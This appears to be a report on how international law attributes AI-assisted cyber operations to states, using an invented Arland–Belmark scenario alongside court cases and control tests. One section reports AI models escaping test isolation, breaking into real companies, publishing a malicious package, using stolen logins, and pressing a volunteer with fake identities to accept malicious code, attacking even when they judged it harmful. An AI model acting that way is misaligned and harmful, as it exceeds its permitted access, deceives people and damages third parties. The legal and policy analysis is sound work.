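**Identity checks.** The American proposal began with a 2021 executive order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), a second order in October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies ensure that their foreign resellers verify foreign users' identities. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That March, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

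The proposed duty to check resellers' customers would probably not have applied to the reseller in the Belmark case, even though that reseller asked no questions. The proposal covered services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). That describes a rented server, but a customer who only sends prompts to somebody else's model is not running their own software.

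Even a rule that covered AI models would have missed some of the cases. A hacker with a stolen key never opens an account, and the GTG-50020 criminals had already found a way to use real people's identity checks. Identity checks would work best against careless contractors and bulk resellers, who seem quite common.

**Remote access to chips.** The US has since attached customer checks to chip exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department made such checks a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China. In November 2026, the department issued a rule on data centres in other countries, whose operators had been able to rent Chinese companies computing power from chips those companies could not freely import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American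 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop such rentals from getting around existing restrictions.

The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It might affect a company like Moonshot, which needs a lot of computing power to develop models. GTG-1002 needed only Anthropic accounts, and the rule would not have revealed who was behind them.

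Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Stealing an electricity network's plans does not itself disrupt the network. Even if Arland used the plans to cause a blackout, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because power was restored.

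GTG-20006 is a closer case. It stole organisations' email, and if any of those organisations were in the EU, their staff could claim that the theft violated their rights to privacy and data protection. But lawyers could dispute whether the AI system "led to" the violation, as the definition requires.

**California's SB 53** gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. The reportable category closest to these operations is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved each attack, so their campaign might have fallen outside the law even if it had caused that much harm.

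Reports under these two laws go to officials, not to the public. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries. These may eventually show how often incidents occur, but they are unlikely to help anyone attribute a particular incident.

### Models that nobody reports on

Martin reports that David Agranovich, the Google security specialist, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless governments encourage or require them to. Lee complains that Chinese AI companies have never shared them. A foreign court would struggle to obtain these companies' records, since Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If Arland's contractor had used DeepSeek's online service, Belmark would probably have had to ask the Chinese government for the records.

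The difficulty with open-weight models is technical, and it is the same for American and Chinese developers. A law could require a developer to describe misuse that it learns about from others, but the developer could not produce logs it never had.

Public reports therefore give a lopsided picture, and counting only those from providers could exaggerate how much state hackers prefer American models. The evidence that Chinese groups use DeepSeek, for example, came from a security firm rather than a provider. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) says the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods. It predicts that most AI-enabled attacks will be less visible than GTG-1002, and calls on developers and policymakers to find better ways to observe them.

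### Proposals for sharing and outside review

The easiest reform is to share findings more widely without publishing everything. Anthropic has moved toward this in Project Glasswing, whose members include about 50 technology and finance companies. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic revised its confidentiality terms so that members could pass security findings to other companies, regulators and the public. A similar arrangement for misuse cases would help the small company that had no access to the GTG-1002 indicators. The objection is that each additional recipient makes a leak to the hackers more likely. Sharing indicators would also do little to help anyone test a claim that a state was responsible.

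More ambitious proposals would create an international body to attribute attacks. Eichensehr describes three:

| Proposed by | Who would belong | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Agree on who carried out illegal operations and settle the resulting disputes |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Investigate attacks, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
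| RAND researchers, 2017 | Experts from companies and universities, with no states | Keep attribution independent of governments |

Such a body would need support from members with different interests, and years to earn a reputation. Eichensehr would keep many separate attributors even if an international body existed, because she worries about losing the benefits they bring. Companies can now publish when they are ready instead of waiting for the most hesitant member, and different audiences can believe different accusers.

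Choosing the body's members is difficult in any case. Member states could protect themselves and their allies, as Arland surely would. Without states, the body would lack their intelligence and could not compel anyone to cooperate. China would be unlikely to accept the findings of a panel of American technology companies, whatever its procedures.

The case for outside review is stronger for AI providers than for security firms, because competing firms can't check a provider's logs. Reviewers would need access to those logs, which would expose innocent customers' messages as well as hackers', especially when the hackers use an account that belongs to a reseller or the owner of a stolen key. A provider would also want to keep its detection methods secret, and if it chose and paid the reviewers, critics would doubt their independence.

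Reviewers could still be useful without publishing anything sensitive. In the invented calculation about GTG-1002, learning that only the known group used the hackers' servers would have raised the probability that it was responsible from 86% to about 97%. A reviewer who had seen the records could confirm or rule out that no one else used the servers, without naming them.

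## When private conduct counts as the state's

Even with complete records, Belmark can learn only what people did. Whether their conduct was Arland's is a legal question. The Articles on State Responsibility set out several rules for attributing conduct to a state, and Belmark has to satisfy only one. Some are much easier to satisfy than others, and they differ on whether conduct still counts as the state's when somebody disobeys orders.

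### Organs of the state

Under Article 4, the official conduct of Arland's intelligence service counts as Arland's own. The article covers every organ of the state, meaning any person or body within the state's structure, whatever their function or rank. Chen and colleagues also give military cyber commands as an example. If an intelligence officer breaks into the electricity company herself, Belmark does not have to prove that anyone ordered her to.

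A group can become a state organ partway through a conflict. Chatham House cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment that armed separatists in eastern Ukraine became organs of Russia once they had joined its military hierarchy. The date on which a volunteer hacking group joined an army could therefore determine whether a particular attack by the group counts as the state's conduct.

Under Article 4, a state can be responsible for the conduct of a group it hasn't formally made one of its organs. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, also treats a group as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state, with no real autonomy. Chen and colleagues imagine a government that combines a private security company and several public bodies in one emergency team and keeps full authority over it. The team could count as an organ even if no law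 mentions it.

Few hacking contractors depend completely on a state. i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor, served dozens of police and security bureaus and sometimes picked its own victims. Chatham House suggests that a hacking company might qualify as completely dependent, depending on its contract, but the contract would have to leave the company almost no decisions of its own.

### Companies with public powers

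Article 5 covers a person or company outside the state's structure if three conditions hold:

- domestic law gives it some governmental authority
- the conduct is an exercise of that authority
- it is acting in that capacity and not for private purposes

If a law requires an internet company to carry out surveillance, the company's conduct counts as the state's when it intercepts a foreign diplomat's messages under that law, but not when it reads a competitor's email to win a contract.

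International law has no settled definition of governmental authority. Collecting foreign intelligence would probably qualify, but Belmark would still have to show that Arland had legally given the contractor this power. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can grant it. An ordinary agreement to supply "network security services" probably does not, and a state that wants deniability has an incentive to avoid clearer wording.

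### Officers who break the rules

Under Article 7, what a state organ does in an official capacity counts as the state's conduct even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. If this rule did not exist, a government could answer every accusation by producing an order its officers had ignored.

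Article 7 does not cover private conduct. An officer who breaks into a bank purely for her own profit is not acting for the state. An officer who uses her agency's secret access to steal for herself is harder to classify, because from outside the theft may look like official work.

The rule also applies to companies with public powers under Article 5, but not to those that merely follow a state's instructions. Belmark would prefer to show that the contractor had such powers, because Arland could not then escape responsibility by proving that the contractor had disobeyed.

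### Instructions, direction or control

Most arguments about proxies concern Article 8. It makes private conduct the state's if the people involved were acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Lawyers often merge these three terms, but Chen and colleagues separate them:

- Instructions are orders or requests for particular conduct. They need not be detailed, but they do not cover anything the private party does beyond them.
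- Direction means guiding the work over time without giving an express order for each step. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, might be an example if anyone ever proved who was behind it.
- Control is the most disputed term, and courts have developed two tests for it.

The International Court of Justice requires effective control, which means that the state must control the specific operation in which the wrong occurred, from beginning to end, and be able to stop it. A state might meet this test by secretly hiring a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, overseeing the work and making sure the program reached its targets.

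Germany's official position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attribution*, adds that the state need not know about or influence every technical detail of an operation. A ministry could therefore control a contractor's operation without knowing which commands the contractor's AI model ran.

### Why the courts disagree about control

The effective control test comes from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for laying mines near Nicaraguan ports and for arming and training the Contras, but it did not treat the Contras' abuses of civilians as American conduct.

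In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the Contras' abuses, even assuming it had played a leading part in financing, organising and equipping them, selecting their targets and planning their operations. The court reasoned that the Contras could still have committed the abuses without American control. By the same reasoning, a state's intelligence service could pay for a hacking group's servers and suggest which ministries to attack without making the state responsible for a particular break-in.

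The Yugoslavia tribunal took a different view in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes during the war in Bosnia. Some of the charges applied only in an international conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, the neighbouring state. They adopted the overall control test, under which a state need only support an organised group and help plan its activities.

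The tribunal reasoned that states should not escape responsibility by acting through private groups. It also distinguished organised groups from hired individuals, because a group with ranks and discipline can carry out a general plan without the state ordering each attack. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required something more specific.

The International Court returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica. The Court called the massacre genocide, but found that the forces had not been completely dependent on Serbia and that Serbia had not ordered or effectively controlled the killings. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide, but not for committing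 it.

The Court accepted that overall control might help decide whether a conflict is international. It rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility because a state answers only for its own conduct, and it thought the test stretched the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility too far. A government can pay an army and help plan its war without deciding to commit each of the army's crimes.

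Chen and colleagues conclude that effective control remains the legal test. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway expressly apply it to cyber operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross prefers overall control for organised groups, and Chatham House says that lawyers generally accept this looser test for responsibility under the laws of war. The difference could matter for some of Russia's proxies in Ukraine.

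Overall control is an attractive test in cyberspace because a state can deliberately keep its involvement just short of effective control. Chen and colleagues think it could become a special rule for cyber operations if states applied it in practice and accepted it as law, but they consider it too early to say that this has happened. Brazil opposes such a change, arguing that the difficulty of tracing hackers must not "lower the bar" for attribution.

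The looser test, overall control, would still miss some proxies. The tribunal designed it for organised armed groups, and volunteers who coordinate through a public chat channel may have no real structure. Chatham House notes that the present rules date from a time when proxies generally needed states to supply their weapons, whereas hackers can now buy tools cheaply. This is a reason to change the rules, but it also limits what overall control could achieve, because a group that buys its malware from criminals and its AI model from a reseller may receive very little state support.

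None of the following is enough under Article 8, according to Chen and colleagues:

- political sympathy or encouragement
- sheltering hackers
- giving them money or tools
- tolerating what they do
- offering general support

### Adopting an operation afterwards

Under Article 11, private conduct also counts as the state's if the state later acknowledges and adopts it, which means accepting responsibility for it.

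The standard example is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which militant students began in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. After the attack, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to keep the hostages to exert pressure. The Court held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the state.

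Chen and colleagues say that adoption must be clear, explicit and come from the highest level of government. Approving of an operation or benefiting from it is not enough. In 2017 President Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections. Chatham House thinks this remark was unlikely to satisfy Article 11, but that it might have done so if he had unequivocally endorsed the hackers as part of a Russian state effort.

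Ireland officially takes the broader view that support, approval or even acquiescence may show that a state has taken ownership of an operation. If acquiescence were enough, Article 11 would cover much of the tolerated hacking that Article 8 excludes.

A state might also adopt a private operation through its actions. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that it could do so by using its own cyber forces to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. Arland might do this by defending the contractor's server while stolen plans were still arriving. Secretly buying the plans a month later would look more like benefiting from the theft than acknowledging it.

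### Five arrangements compared

The table applies both control tests to five ways a foreign network might be attacked. The overall control column assumes that courts would extend that test to unarmed organised groups, which is far from certain.

| Arrangement | Under effective control | Under overall control | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence officer uses a commercial model | The state's conduct under Article 4, with no need for a control test | The same | Whether she was acting officially |
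| A contractor breaks in on a specific order | The state's conduct, because it followed instructions | The same | What the order covered |
| A contractor breaks in speculatively and sells the result | The contractor's own conduct, at least until the sale | Possibly the state's, if it supports the firm and helps to plan its work | Whether the state asked for anything beforehand |
| Students do work that suits the state | The students' own conduct | The students' own conduct | Whether anyone assigned them the work |
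| A state leaves a criminal gang alone | The gang's own conduct | The gang's own conduct | Whether the state ordered or planned the attack |

The officer is the easiest case. It makes no difference whether she uses an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen API key.

The dispute over the ordered break-in is likely to be about what Arland's instructions covered. If Arland asked for the network plans, its instructions cover stealing them. If the contractor also locked the company's computers and demanded a ransom for itself, Arland could say that this was private business. Belmark would then have to show that Arland controlled the operation as a whole.

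A speculative break-in may become state conduct partway through. If a Chinese ministry gave i-Soon directions after the firm had broken into the religious organisation's email, as prosecutors allege, what i-Soon did under those directions could be China's conduct even if the original break-in was not. An accuser might therefore have to divide a single intrusion into stages.

A standing request is a harder case. A ministry might tell a firm to bring it anything the firm can get from foreign energy companies. Instructions need not be detailed, but they must relate to the operation in question, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such a broad request covers a break-in the ministry did not know about.

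The students resemble GTG-10007, the group in Changsha whose collection matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Such a match is a reason to look for a client, but it doesn't prove that anyone instructed the group. If the students were working for a security company, Belmark's lawyers would still need to connect that company's order to the state.

Chatham House thinks that large ransomware groups such as LockBit are unlikely to meet the test in Article 8, though this depends on the facts. For example, if Russian intelligence tasked Evil Corp with particular attacks, as Britain says, those attacks could count as Russia's conduct even if the gang's bank frauds did not. Russia may still breach a separate duty of due diligence by tolerating the frauds.

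### The model as the operator's tool

An AI model could do most of the technical work in any of these five cases. Most lawyers who have considered the question think this does not change whose conduct it is. Milanovic (2020) explains that a state is an abstract entity that can act only through human beings, and that attribution treats some of their conduct as the state's. A model has no legal personality, so a state cannot appoint or instruct it in the sense of the Articles. It is a tool, and attribution depends on the person who used it.

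Two papers from October 2026 apply this reasoning to autonomous systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that when a military cyber command deploys such a system, Article 4 attributes the action to the state regardless of who or what executed it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* agrees, and adds that autonomy complicates the responsibility of individuals, not states. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska likewise argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility.

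This settles only what a state owes other states. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a government could keep perfect records of who authorised an operation and never show them to its parliament.

Attribution under Articles 4 and 8 depends on people's official positions and whose instructions they followed, not on what they intended. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, and they are concerned that automated defences might block or reroute traffic in another country without anyone deciding that they should. But an official who switches on an automated defence is still an official when it does something unexpected. Intent may matter later, when a court decides whether the state broke a particular obligation.

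Treating the model as a tool also explains why the provider does not become a state agent by renting it out. A literal-minded reader could argue that Anthropic may have been acting on a state's instructions, because the GTG-1002 hackers told Claude what to do and Claude ran on servers Anthropic controlled.

Article 8 concerns people or companies that carry out a task for a state. Anthropic sold a general service to customers who lied about their identity, and it banned their accounts when it found out. Selling such a service to a state's agents does not make the company's conduct the state's.

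If a provider's staff knowingly carried out a break-in at a government's request, Article 8 could apply. If a law gave the provider surveillance duties, Article 5 might apply instead. In either case, only the break-in or the surveillance would count as the state's conduct, and the rest of the company's business would remain private.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to copy an electricity company's plans and leave everything else alone. While looking for a password, the agent resets a control system and cuts off power to a hospital.

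If an Arland intelligence officer was running the agent, the power cut is probably Arland's conduct. Article 7 was written for officials who disobey orders rather than for software that departs from them, but it makes Arland's position very weak. Arland would be responsible if the officer had deliberately cut the power against orders, so it can hardly avoid responsibility because she followed her orders but the agent departed from them. Germany holds that the rule also applies when only part of an operation exceeds what the state authorised.

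If the contractor was running the agent, Arland has a better defence. It ordered a theft, not a power cut, and conduct that goes beyond a state's instructions cannot be attributed to the state on the basis of those instructions. Belmark has two possible replies.

It can argue that the power cut was an integral part of the operation, because the agent was still looking for the plans when it caused the damage. Or it can try to prove that Arland had effective control of the whole operation. The International Law Commission's commentary says that conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable even if those involved ignored particular instructions.

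The speed of an AI agent makes effective control harder to prove. The test includes being able to stop the operation, and Arland could argue that it couldn't, because nobody at the ministry or the contractor was watching. The test allows this argument, though it would be strange if a state could reduce its responsibility by supervising its proxies less.

The same mistake by the same agent could therefore have different legal results, depending on who started the agent. This gives a government that expects accidents a reason to have contractors run its agents. Just Security, a website on national security law, warns that agents ordered to attack real targets could cause an escalating conflict if their operators lost control of them.

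### Proposals to rely on foreseeability

Some lawyers want state responsibility to depend less on intentions and more on consequences. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state which deploys an AI system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should be responsible for the harm it could reasonably have foreseen.

Marques divides causation into a factual question, whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and a legal one, whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. Stuxnet spread beyond the industrial systems it was apparently meant for, and he considers that kind of risk foreseeable. He would also hold a state responsible if an outsider corrupted its AI system by a well-known method, such as tampering with the training data. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented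 manipulation might break the connection.

This would spare Belmark from having to work out, after the power cut, what the agent or its operator had meant to do. Governments already take a similar approach in politics. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* (2026) that two pieces of malicious software, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread far beyond what their makers probably intended in 2017. Western governments still blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Martin thinks whoever owns an AI agent should be accountable for it in the same way.

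As a rule of attribution, though, foreseeability has several problems:

- Marques relies mainly on the law on the use of force, which considers an attack's scale and effects. These may show how serious an act was, but not whose act it was. A criminal gang can also cause a foreseeable power cut.
- It would do little about espionage, since copying a set of plans has no effects comparable to those of a physical attack.
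- It could make the law more lenient towards state organs. Article 7 has no exception for surprises, so a state that can't currently plead that its own officers' agent behaved unpredictably might gain a new defence.
- Applied to contractors, it could make a state answer for private conduct that it merely failed to prevent. Governments that oppose a lower bar for attribution would probably object.

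There is also disagreement about how much anyone can foresee. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop where legal and technical experts concluded that existing law still applies to cyber operations that use AI. But they noted that malware that rewrites its own code may have less foreseeable results, and some participants wanted to keep the legal conclusions under review as the technology develops.

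A narrower use of foreseeability might avoid most of these problems. Courts would still use Articles 4 and 8 to decide whether an operation was the state's, and foreseeability would help them decide what the operation included. If Arland ordered a contractor to use an agent known to exceed its limits, a court could treat the resulting damage as part of what Arland had ordered.

### Intrusions that no state ordered

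In the summer of 2026 several AI systems attacked real targets although nobody had asked them to. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. Anthropic checked its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth:

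- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It used stolen logins from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
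- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real.

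The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. If one of them had been in Belmark, its investigators might have found a persistent intruder and traced it to the United States. But private companies were running the tests, and there is no sign that the American government ordered or controlled the break-ins, so on those facts they were not acts of the United States.

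The model's nationality does not matter either. According to Ciaran Martin, the security expert Bruce Schneier wondered what kind of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had entered Hugging Face. Many people would probably have blamed Beijing, but a private Chinese company's failed test would not have been an act of the Chinese state.

The result could change if a government became involved. Suppose an American agency learned that a test had given a company access to Belmark's electricity network, and told the company to keep the access and collect information. From then on, the company's spying could count as the conduct of the United States under Article 8. If the agency had only commissioned a test on a closed network, the original break-in would probably fall outside its instructions.

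The British case is different because a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the test. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

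In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. AISI describes abuse of the site and attempted attacks through it, not a break-in to GitHub's own systems, although Martin writes that an agent "breached GitHub". AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

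Under Article 4, the agents' actions probably count as Britain's. AISI belongs to a government department, and testing AI models is its official work. Nobody at AISI wanted the agents to deceive a volunteer, but attribution does not depend on that.

For Britain to have committed an internationally wrongful act, it must also have breached an obligation. A failed attempt to plant code in a volunteer project is hard to describe as coercing another state. An accuser might claim a violation of sovereignty instead, but Britain has maintained since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule for cyber operations. If the code had spread and shut down a foreign hospital, Britain would have faced a much more serious case.

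The incidents also make it harder for any government to say that it could not have foreseen such behaviour. When Anthropic recreated part of its tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

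## What an accusing state has to prove

Even if Belmark proves that Arland's intelligence service directed every step of the theft, it must also show that the theft broke a rule of international law. If it can't name one, better evidence of Arland's involvement won't help its legal case, though it may be useful politically.

### Three rules that Arland might have broken

The most serious charge an accusing state might make is that the operation broke the UN Charter's ban on threatening or using force against another state. To judge whether a cyber operation counts as force, governments generally compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. An operation that killed people or wrecked a power station would probably qualify. France and the Netherlands have left open whether one that caused no physical damage could also qualify.

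The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide for itself, such as who governs it or which allies it has. On a narrow reading, Arland breaks the rule only if it tries to force Belmark's government to change a decision. On a wider reading, Arland also breaks it if it deprives Belmark of control over the matter. Britain leaned towards the wider reading in 2022, when its attorney general cited cutting off essential energy supplies or medical services as examples of coercion.

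Governments disagree most about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. All of them accept the principle, but they differ on whether breaking into a computer can violate it without force or coercion. The British government thinks it cannot. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he was not persuaded that the general principle implied a further rule for cyber operations.

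Many other governments, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands, treat sovereignty as a rule of its own, though they disagree about how much harm violates it. Germany would disregard negligible effects. The African Union, which has 55 member states, declared in 2024 that there is no minimum, so unauthorised access by a foreign state is enough. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, assesses violations mainly by whether there was damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government.

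The United States has avoided choosing a side. In 2016, the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on another state's devices may sometimes be unlawful but are not automatically so, particularly if they have little or no effect (Visek, 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*).

Britain's opponents can cite a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that British minesweepers had violated Albania's sovereignty by searching its waters without permission, although the Court did not find that they had used force or coerced anyone. The usual reply is that the ships were physically in Albanian waters, whereas hackers operate from abroad. But if that difference is decisive, a state can lawfully do remotely what it is forbidden to do in person, and small countries that can't retaliate have no legal complaint.

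This is how the two ends of the debate would apply to four things Arland might do:

| Arland's operation | If sovereignty is not a separate rule | If any unauthorised access violates sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the network plans | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Publishes invented news before an election | Probably no breach, unless it is coercive | Much the same, since Arland broke into nothing |
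| Deletes voters from the electoral roll | Probably unlawful intervention | Breach of both rules |
| Cuts off the power | Probably unlawful intervention, and possibly force | Breach of sovereignty and probably of the other rules |

### Why spying is the hardest case

Most known state operations that used AI were espionage, including those of GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, the Chinese and Russian groups that Anthropic caught using Claude. No treaty generally bans spying in peacetime. *Cyber Red Flags*, by the European technology policy think tank interface, notes that the Tallinn experts concluded that spying is not unlawful in itself, although the methods used may be.

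Defenders of this view point out that almost every government able to spy does so, and that states rarely claim that spying on them is illegal. Customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires, so a ban is hard to establish when states widely ignore it. Critics respond that governments hide their spying and deny it when caught, which suggests they don't believe they have a right to do it. Under the African Union's view of sovereignty, no special ban is needed, because a spy who breaks into a computer in another state already violates that state's sovereignty.

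The victim's identity can also matter. GTG-20006 targeted embassies, and under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations an embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. The rule clearly forbids the host country from stealing them. Lawyers disagree about whether it also applies to a third country, as Russia would be if it hacked the French embassy in Kyiv.

A state's communications with its lawyers may also be protected. In 2013 Australian agents seized papers from a lawyer representing Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. The next year the International Court ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers. The order was temporary, and Timor-Leste later dropped the case, so the Court never decided whether Australia had broken the law. But if Arland and Belmark were in arbitration over a power cable, Belmark would have a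 much stronger complaint about the theft of its lawyers' email than about the theft of the network plans.

Spying can also cause damage by accident. If Arland's AI agent cut off a hospital's power while looking for the plans, Belmark could complain about the power cut even if the copying was lawful. Without such damage, Belmark might be unable to name a rule that most governments would agree Arland had broken, even with excellent evidence of what Arland did.

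### An election campaign and a power cut

If Arland uses an AI model to write thousands of dishonest articles attacking Belmark's prime minister before an election, it is hard to call them coercion, because voters remain free to ignore them. Chatham House reports that several governments think interfering with electoral infrastructure to manipulate the vote could be unlawful intervention, as could large disinformation campaigns in some circumstances.

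The case would be stronger if the articles gave a false polling date, because voters who were misled would lose their chance to vote. It would be stronger still if Arland altered the electoral roll. Belmark might also have to show that the campaign had some effect, since lawyers disagree about whether a failed attempt counts. That could be difficult. The French agency with the invented news sites seems to have attracted few real readers.

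A power cut has much more obvious effects. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so the laws of war were also relevant. In peacetime, a government could easily identify a rule that such an attack broke, at least if it accepted that sovereignty is a rule.

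The next difficulty is proving the accusation. Courts expect stronger evidence for graver accusations, so Belmark would need to be surer of Arland's role in a blackout that killed people than in a campaign of fake news.

### What the International Court has required

The International Law Commission deliberately left questions of evidence out of the Articles on State Responsibility. The closest guidance comes from a few judgments of the International Court of Justice, none of which involved computers.

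In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, or oblige it to prove its innocence. But because that control made it hard for Britain to collect direct evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

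Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

Belmark faces a similar obstacle, since the best evidence is in Arland's ministries. But Arland's government could fail to notice a connection leaving a rented server, whereas a lookout can see a ship laying mines. Belmark's evidence may also be consistent with the contractor stealing the plans on its own initiative.

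Belmark also cannot count on the Court to obtain the order for it. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to hand over some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. When Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to demand full copies.

**Oil Platforms.** In 1987 a missile hit a US-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and in 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. It later told the International Court of Justice that it had acted in self-defence.

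The Court found in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. The evidence about the mine was better, since other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that Iraq had been laying mines too. (They rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds.)

Matching malicious software is much like matching the serial numbers on mines. A match shows whose weapon it probably was, but someone else may have used it, and copying a program is easier than stealing a mine.

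*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) quotes Rosalyn Higgins, one of the judges in the case, who complained that the Court never explained what standard of proof it was applying. She could find only a general agreement that graver charges need more convincing evidence.

The Court was clearer in its 2007 **Bosnian Genocide** judgment, where it held that evidence for charges of exceptional gravity must be "fully conclusive", and that the same standard applies to proving that the acts were the state's. When Bosnia relied on circumstantial evidence of an intention to destroy a people, that intention had to be the only reasonable conclusion from that evidence. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the Court's next major genocide judgment, argues that these tests almost guarantee that the Court will rarely find that a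 state committed genocide.

On 19 November 2026 the Court made such a finding for the first time, against Myanmar, according to the AFP story *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The case shows that a state can be held to have committed even the gravest wrong on contested evidence. It is probably less useful for accusations about hackers. The crimes took place during a military operation in 2017, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). An army is an organ of the state, so the accuser doesn't have to prove that it was working for the state.

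### How certain Belmark should be

Lawyers commonly distinguish four standards of proof. The last column of this table applies them to the invented calculation about GTG-1002, which put the chance that the known group had acted on China's orders at about 60%. The comparison is rough because courts do not use percentages.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Where it appears | Is 60% enough? |
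|---|---|---|---|
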